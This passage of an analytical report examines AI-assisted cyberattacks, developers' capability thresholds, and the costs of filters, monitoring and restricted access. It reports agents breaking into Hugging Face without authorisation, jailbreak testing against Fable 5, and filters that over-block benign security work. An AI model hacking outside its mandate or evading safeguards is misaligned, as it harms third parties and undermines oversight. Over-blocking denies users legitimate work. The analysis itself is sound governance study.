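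*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that a security company's network of decoy servers received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. The decoys logged attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, and they couldn't show whether an attack would have worked because nobody could break into them.

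By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation. There may have been some real victims. An OffSeq threat-tracking page lists confirmed break-ins to devices made by Palo Alto Networks. According to Arghire's (2026) *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, a related flaw reopened a similar route for attacks in November.

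The documented damage is far smaller than people had feared, but that doesn't prove the fear was unjustified. There may have been few successful attacks because the flaws were hard to exploit in practice, or because millions of people installed the fix in time. The emergency also took a good deal of work and disrupted some access to websites, which a count of break-ins would leave out.

### Why the public record is incomplete

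An attack by AI enters the public record only if someone detects it, recognises AI's part in it and publishes the finding. The number of recorded attacks is therefore

recorded attacks = all attacks × share detected × share recognised as AI × share published.

If each share were a half, ten recorded attacks would imply 80 in total. If each were a fifth, they would imply 1,250. (These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

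Clumsy attacks are easier to detect, so quieter ones might never appear in the record. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to spot. Even OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents, working from its own network, had broken into another company.

AI's part in an attack is hard to recognise because each developer sees only its own platform. Anthropic could watch the spies using Claude, but would not have seen them using a rival's model. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but could not tell which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer sees how it is used. This gap matters more as open-weight models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 assessment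 in which one such model, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, in one of ten attempts.

Outsiders also have to rely heavily on the vendor's word about who was responsible. Anthropic had the logs behind its attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE ATT&CK more cautiously lists the same attackers as having a "likely China nexus". Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI companies can gain attention by announcing how dangerous their models are, but these companies also have reasons to play down harm their products have done. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they report.

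Public databases can also introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor recorded Google's zero-day discovery twice, with AI-written summaries, so anyone counting entries would count one attack as two. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) refers only to hackers. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026) attributes the attack to groups backed by North Korea, China and Russia, although Google had blamed criminals.

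More recent reports suggest that such activity is growing, but they don't provide a reliable total. Meta said in August 2026 that its AI had hacked another company, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in September Google found attackers using AI more autonomously in live operations. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists more than 30 numbered groups under a misuse report that Anthropic published the same month, though some may not have been hackers.

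### Comparing the record with the estimates

The espionage campaign and the zero-day exploit are both evidence for the misuse route. They affect different parts of the estimates, because AI mainly increased the number of targets the spies could attack, while it gave the criminals a new way to break in. The PHP case mostly supports the claim that AI helps defenders find serious flaws. It also shows that a discovery can put people at risk before they have a fix, but the leak caused that danger, regardless of whether AI or a person found the flaws.

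The espionage campaign fits poorly with one result from Murray and colleagues. Their model predicted lower losses from state espionage because it relied on simulated expert judgments that AI would hinder skilled attackers. Claude did hinder the group by inventing results, but the group still used it for most of the work. One campaign isn't enough to tell whether such groups do more damage overall with AI, especially when nobody has published the losses it caused.

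The Hugging Face incident belongs to the other route, unauthorised action. Because there are no attackers to count, the usual formula would give an expected loss of zero. An estimate for this route could multiply the number of agent runs by the chance that a run leads to a break-in and by the average damage. For example, 10 million runs a year, a one-in-a-million chance and $1 million in damage per break-in would give an expected loss of $10 million a year. (These figures are also invented.) Runs also can't be treated as independent when agents can recruit each other.

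The incident also showed that skills measured on simulated networks can work against a real company, which had been in doubt. The agents combined logins that people had carelessly left in public with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski, by contrast, wrote that the campaigns seen so far had exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI did not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. The agents also had far more computing power than most criminals could afford, so the incident is better evidence of what models can do than of what an ordinary attack would cost.

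None of the four cases has a dollar figure for losses that could test the estimates of billions a year. The lack of a recorded catastrophe is only weak evidence against the largest estimates, because they depend on rare events. If a catastrophic attack had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would still be an 86% chance of seeing none in three years.

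## The ability levels at which developers change course

Because estimates of expected harm are so uncertain, developers mostly base release decisions on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer must apply stronger protections. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm.

For the dental clinics, a capability threshold might be "the model can break into the booking system without human help". A risk threshold might be "the release adds no more than $5 million a year to the clinics' losses". A developer can test for the break-in in a laboratory, but can only estimate the added losses. A model can also cross one threshold without crossing the other. A very capable model might add almost nothing to losses, while a weaker one that only saves each thief some time might add more than $5 million a year if enough thieves use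 it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set both a limit on harm and measurable signs of danger. A developer would first state the most harm it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then choose the signs and match each one to a level of protection that keeps the harm below that limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and none reached 25% on the first step.

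### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Secure the model during development; have safeguards against misuse before release and against misaligned actions before large-scale internal use |
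| Critical | Either attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" by finding and developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", with tools but no human intervention, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve |

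A hardened system is one whose owner has added defences and closed the easy ways in.

Suppose a thief asks a model to explain a published exploit for an old version of the clinics' booking software, then attacks the clinics one at a time. The model's help falls below High. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, puts help with known attack methods in its lowest tier. If an agent takes a list of reasonably well-protected clinics and robs all of them on its own, its ability is rated High, because the thief's working hours no longer limit the number of break-ins.

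If an agent finds an unknown flaw in the dental booking software and writes a working exploit without help, it has produced a zero-day exploit. This alone makes it High rather than Critical, because the software is not a hardened critical system. An agent that could do the same to up-to-date browsers, phones and power-station controls would be Critical. A model that can do it to only one browser is harder to classify, because OpenAI doesn't specify how many hardened systems count as "many".

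To rate a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best harness available. It treats the results as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. Certain scores, chosen in advance, indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, but they aren't conclusive. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

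### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Hacking had no formal threshold, but Anthropic listed it among the abilities it would keep investigating. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and a published set of safety goals. According to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the thresholds it has updated since then concern the automation of AI research and new biological and chemical weapons.

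Anthropic has made its main decisions about hacking by judging particular models. It restricted Mythos Preview in April. In November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could get longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Without a written threshold, Anthropic can act on dangers that nobody foresaw. But outsiders can't predict what will trigger the next restriction, and if Anthropic doesn't impose one, they can't show that it broke a promise.

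Google DeepMind set a formal threshold in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold depends on expected harm as well as ability, a laboratory test can't settle whether a model has reached it.

### What OpenAI paused for Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's best score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

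On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection against theft of the model.

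The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after new requirements were in place.

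OpenAI's written rule was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. That fits the rule if those controls count as the specified safeguards, but the 2025 framework contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level to compare them with. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work.

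### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 known flaws in the browser engine V8, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. This removed one reason to think the model might be below the Critical threshold. It couldn't show that Astra was above the threshold, because ExploitBench gives the model the official fix for each flaw, while the Critical definition is about flaws that nobody knows of.

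The score may also partly reflect memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens, which memory of old exploits can't explain. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. This is direct evidence of the ability in the Critical definition, though only in one piece of software.

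OpenAI's experts then tested whether Astra could attack hardened software without guidance. They gave it a goal, the source code, some standard tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's sandbox. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

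Irregular's outside tests were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with 15% for Sol. Its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The evidence clearly showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws without help, but it was less clear whether it could do so in "many" hardened critical systems. A strict reader could have used Irregular's results to argue for High. The higher rating still seems reasonable, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, and rating a Critical model too low would probably do more damage than putting extra protections on a High one.

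### A rating doesn't decide who gets access

The first model that OpenAI treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released to ordinary customers in February 2026. Treating it as High was a precaution, since OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model for approved security professionals, is also rated only High.

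The two models have the same rating because OpenAI rates what a model could do if it didn't refuse. Making a model more permissive lets customers use more of its ability without necessarily changing that ability. OpenAI's test of advanced security requests shows how far permissiveness and ability can diverge.

| Model | Rating | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Almost none |
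| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | 95% |
| Astra, in a version for approved defenders | Critical | 3.5% |

Astra is the most capable of the three, but it completes far fewer of these requests than GPT-5.6-Cyber because of its safeguards. OpenAI decides on access separately from a model's rating, based on whether the safeguards and the choice of customers make severe harm unlikely enough. A Critical rating therefore doesn't forbid a release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it, and limited its strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

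### Are capability thresholds clear enough?

A developer can set a capability threshold before it has a product to sell. OpenAI published its current definition of Critical almost 16 months before the Astra announcement, so it didn't have to invent a standard with a launch pending. A developer can also test for an ability before release, whereas losses appear only afterward. And outsiders can compare a published promise with what the company does. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

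These advantages depend on clear wording, which is hard to achieve. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers could take to mean either faster progress in AI abilities or more productive researchers. The company had to clarify this soon after publishing version 3.0 of its policy. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the judgment was about a single model and the statement to investors was about the company's overall progress. But it is difficult for anyone else to check a threshold that a company can meet through a forecast.

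### Ability is not harm

Critics also object that capability thresholds don't measure what people ultimately care about. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, a model that raised that cost by a tenth would add $50 billion a year, which falls short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover smaller harms, but a High or Critical rating includes no estimate of those harms.

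If a dollar limit replaced these thresholds, a company that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that kept it under the limit, because estimates of AI's effect on losses can differ by more than a factor of ten. A working exploit is harder to explain away. The combination that Stelling and colleagues recommend seems better than either threshold alone, provided the developer publishes its reasoning linking ability to harm.

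OpenAI considers marginal risk when it chooses safeguards. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that set their standards relative to competitors' could weaken them together. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits this only partly, because its standards could still fall to just above those of a careless competitor.

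### Developers grade themselves

OpenAI chose Astra's tests, interpreted the results and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Its rating of Astra's ability doesn't look self-serving, since a High rating would have been more convenient and partly defensible. Its decision about the safeguards deserves more suspicion, because the launch depended on it.

Independent checks are weak across the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks overall scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Seven scored zero on internal audit. These scores cover written commitments as of December 2025, so a company may do more or less in practice. Outsiders can't always tell who does the assessing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says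 the team remains.

Outside testing helps readers question a developer's rating. OpenAI, for example, published the failures as well as the successes from Irregular's tests on hardened targets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. But if testers can't stop a launch, the company still makes the final decision.

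### A gradual rise treated as a step

Models' abilities rise fairly smoothly, but thresholds divide them into levels. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal between February and the summer. The framework requires much less protection during development for a model just below the Critical threshold than for one just above it, though the two may be almost equally dangerous.

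Developers can make the change at a threshold less abrupt by acting early. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and says it has strengthened its protections against hacking with every launch since February. Treating a model as having crossed the threshold when the evidence is uncertain adds a further margin of safety, but honest customers may then face restrictions because of an ability the model doesn't have.

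OpenAI has since proposed relying less on a few fixed levels. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risk, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. Developers would then have to justify each run even if the model had crossed no new threshold. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

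## What protecting a public model costs and who pays

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical because it judged the model's safeguards good enough. Developers use several layers of safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Each layer costs money to build and run, and sometimes blocks people who are doing nothing wrong.

### Refusals, filters and rerouting

The first layer is training the model to decline dangerous requests, so it should refuse a thief who asks for code to rob a dental clinic. But the model can usually judge a request only from the conversation. It may refuse an employee of the booking company who needs the same code to test a fix, or help a thief who has a good cover story.

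OpenAI tested this layer with requests meant to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The test doesn't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, or how much lawful work the model turns away. If the other layers caught nine in ten of the requests that got through this one, less than 1% of the total would get past them all. The real share could well be higher, because a request that gets past one layer is more likely than average to get past the next.

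Filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate AI systems that check a conversation as it happens. Fable's filters examine what the user asks and what the model writes. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used filters that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. Activations may contain signs of misuse that are missing from the text.

Requests are hard to filter when they look the same whether or not the user is honest. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity filters to sort requests into four groups. The table shows what Anthropic wanted Fable 5's filters to do with each group.

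| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
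| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic blocks part of the third group on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin": a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many of the false alarms at launch resulted from that choice. Security researchers noticed the false alarms at once. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads a hacking research team at IBM, complained that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the filters.

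When Fable 5's filters flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user received a notice. Rerouting means a false alarm does less harm, because an honest user gets a weaker answer instead of none. The notice lets users work around the restriction or complain about it, which they couldn't do if they didn't know about it. Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that users could not see, which covered work on developing frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, according to a Wired report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted.

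Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the gap between their scores shows how much the filters reduce performance for honest users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The filters therefore prevented Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete. On a test of scientific work, the 5.2 versions scored 75.3% and 74.6%, too close to tell apart.

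### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people. Suppose thieves run 100 of a model's million sessions, and the filter blocks 99% of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's. It blocks 99 sessions run by thieves and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the sessions it blocks are run by thieves.

In general,

share of alarms that are real = *b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*),

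where *b* is the share of sessions that involve misuse, *s* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of innocent sessions that it flags. In the example, this is 0.0001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or about 1%. The next table changes only *f*.

| Innocent sessions flagged | False alarms | Thieves' sessions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
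| 5% | 49,995 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. If the true figure was 4% and one session in a hundred involved misuse, at least three quarters of the alarms were false. If only one in 10,000 involved misuse, at least 399 of every 400 were false. Anthropic would not consider all of these alarms mistakes, because it meant to block penetration testing on Fable even when the tester had the owner's permission.

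A filter can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. As an invented example, suppose each false alarm costs an honest user $2 in lost time, and one in a hundred of the thieves' sessions would have led to a $200,000 break-in. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the filter costs honest users about $20,000 and prevents $198,000 in expected losses. But if nine in ten of the thieves switch to an equally good open-weight model, the filter prevents only $19,800, slightly less than it costs. In both cases, honest users bear the cost, while the benefit goes to clinics that may never have used the model.

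### How Anthropic adjusted Fable's filters

Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours of testing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and it aims for its filters to make them so slow and costly that it can step in before anyone uses them widely. The outside testers' failure to find one suggests that the filters made attacks substantially more costly, at least for those testers.

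The US government responded to a much smaller failure by applying export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so on 12 June, three days after the launch, it cut off every customer from both models. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

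When Anthropic examined the report, it found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, which makes the claim easier to check. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which inconvenienced programmers.

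Anthropic later proposed a scale for rating such failures. It starts with what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, and a failure that adds nothing normally gets the lowest rating. A shared scale might prevent another costly response to a minor finding, but companies and governments would still have to agree on what counts as a gain.

Anthropic has since loosened the filters. At launch, they rerouted almost all questions about biology, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Anthropic replaced the biology filter in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer reroutes. Most everyday medical questions now get through, but professional drug research still doesn't.

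With Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of this drop came from a rule change, so it doesn't measure the filters' accuracy alone. The filters now allow the model to search for vulnerabilities, which defenders had wanted, but they still reroute requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests.

Interruptions also cost the developer sales. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

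Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned customers that its checks could similarly slow, pause or stop lawful work, including long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to security. Some of these checks look for unauthorised actions by the model. If one of them pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. But a task that a company runs through its own software stops, so the company could lose a night's work if there is a false alarm at midnight.

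### Watching accounts and keeping records

Some attacks are made up of requests that each look harmless, so developers also watch how an account behaves over days or weeks. OpenAI, for example, has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

Looking at several sessions together can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each innocent session has a 1% chance of triggering a filter, and a typical customer has 20 sessions a month. In a month, about 18% of innocent customers would trigger it at least once, but only about 0.1% would trigger it three times or more. A thief whose sessions nearly all trigger it would reach three almost immediately. This calculation assumes that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely, which is wrong for people who work in security. A penetration tester may trigger the filter every day and look just like the thief, so account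 monitoring tends to wrongly flag the same group of honest users as the filters do.

A developer has to keep sessions in order to compare them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required everything customers send to and receive from Fable and Mythos models to be kept for 30 days. The rule mainly affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, because Anthropic already kept ordinary users' conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can read a stored conversation only in limited circumstances, such as after an automatic system flags it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic doesn't use these records for training and deletes nearly all of them after 30 days.

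Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing their data in this way conflicted with privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The requirement could shut out even a hospital that never asked the model a dangerous question.

Anthropic responded with a system, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. The system automatically monitors a rolling window of activity and sends any warnings to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer also has to find staff to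 deal with the warnings.

This should work well against a stolen login or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to catch both. It would do much less if the customer were the attacker, because the customer receives the warnings. A large bank is unlikely to be an attacker, so this weakness may matter little if Anthropic offers the system only to organisations it has good reason to trust.

OpenAI has tested a different way to divide the work, called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong, even if the customer preferred not to report it.

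Anthropic made this concession before its own system was ready. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, eligible customers could still use the model without any stored records. This temporarily exempted them from a safeguard that Anthropic had considered necessary for detecting the most sophisticated attacks. Anthropic may have judged these customers to be low risk, but it also presented the change as a response to their complaints.

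### Do list prices include the risk?

Anthropic's list prices, in dollars per million tokens, don't follow the pattern of insurance pricing, under which a model with fewer safeguards would normally cost more.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Buyers | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Selected organisations | $25 | $125 |
| Fable 5 | June | Anyone | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5 | June | Selected organisations | $10 | $50 |
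| Fable 5.2 | November | Anyone | $8 | $40 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Approved organisations | $8 | $40 |

Anthropic kept Fable 5's prices for Fable 5.1, except that it cut the charge for rereading text the model had already processed by 75%. This made typical work about 25% cheaper, and work that relies heavily on agents up to 45% cheaper. Anthropic then cut all these charges by a fifth for Fable 5.2. For the same number of tokens, a typical job that cost $100 with Fable 5 would cost about $60 with Fable 5.2, and one that relies heavily on agents as little as $44.

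Equal prices could still include a charge for risk. Mythos can do more harm per request, but Anthropic vets its buyers, so the two effects on price could cancel out. However, cancelling exactly in both June and November would be a strange coincidence. The optional fast mode also costs the same for both 5.2 versions, at $16 and $80, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

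The price cuts also count against the idea that price is based on danger. Mythos 5 cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, even though it was about as strong or somewhat stronger.

Computing costs and demand explain the prices better. The surcharges depend on the service the customer chooses. Fast mode costs twice as much and produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, and having work done only on computers in the US costs 10% extra. Anthropic was short of computing capacity when it launched Fable 5, so it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately until it had enough capacity.

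Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, justified the price by the model's performance, which she said gave customers a "lower overall cost per task", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The comparison with Opus doesn't show whether the higher price also reflects security risk, because a more capable model tends to be more useful and more expensive to run as well as more dangerous.

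Mythos Preview's high price is the most likely to include a hidden charge for risk. Outsiders can't distinguish such a charge from ordinary costs and profit without knowing what the model cost to run. Even if the price included one, it can't have limited use much, because Anthropic chose the customers and gave them large credits.

Raising the price would be a poor way to deter thieves. Suppose a thief uses Fable 5.2 for jobs that cost $24 each, and one in ten brings in $2,000. The thief takes in an average of $200 per job, so Anthropic would have to raise the price more than eightfold to make the thefts unprofitable. Honest programmers would pay the same increase on every job of that size.

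Because of the security risk, customers face refusals, weaker answers, identity checks, stored records and delays. Protecting a model also takes staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, partly by moving people from other teams.

These burdens fall unevenly. A security researcher could run into the filters often while paying the same list price as an accountant who might never notice them. Customers can avoid some of the burdens by choosing a different model. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, is cheaper to run, does better on many tasks and comes without the data retention requirement, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

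## Releasing the strongest versions only to approved users

Filters restrict every customer as a possible thief, so they hinder many honest ones. A developer that knows who its customers are can offer a less restricted model to those it trusts and keep it from everyone else.

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step, usually until anyone can use it. With trusted access, the developer gives verified users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, and the public may never get that model. Withholding a model means giving it to nobody outside the company.

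Suppose the company that makes the dental booking software gets a new model in March. In a staged release, the thief gets the same model in May, so the company has two months to find and fix flaws in its software. Under trusted access, the thief gets only a version that refuses to write exploits. If the AI developer withholds the model, neither the company nor the thief gets it, and nothing changes for the clinics unless a rival developer releases a similar model.

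OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it after release. Frontier models now mostly run on their developers' computers, so developers can cut off access at any stage.

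Developers often combine these methods. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking functions for a few testers, gave the model first to a limited set of organisations, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and its rival Google. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to its Mythos Preview model. They could use it to check their own systems and open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, which covered much of the cost. Anthropic did not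 plan to sell this model to the public, but it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them by how much damage an attack could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose when only a few organisations can have a model, because a repair at one of these companies protects far more people than a repair at a company where an attack would affect few. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

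Two hundred organisations is still a small share of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, the project would have reached one in a thousand.

Anthropic said on 2 June that it was not releasing Mythos more widely because, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. The way Fable's filters worked helps reconcile the release with that statement. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and at launch it settled for strong ones that also blocked a good deal of legitimate security work.

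### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic picked its Glasswing partners, but customers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. At first the programme had a single level, with reduced cybersecurity safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

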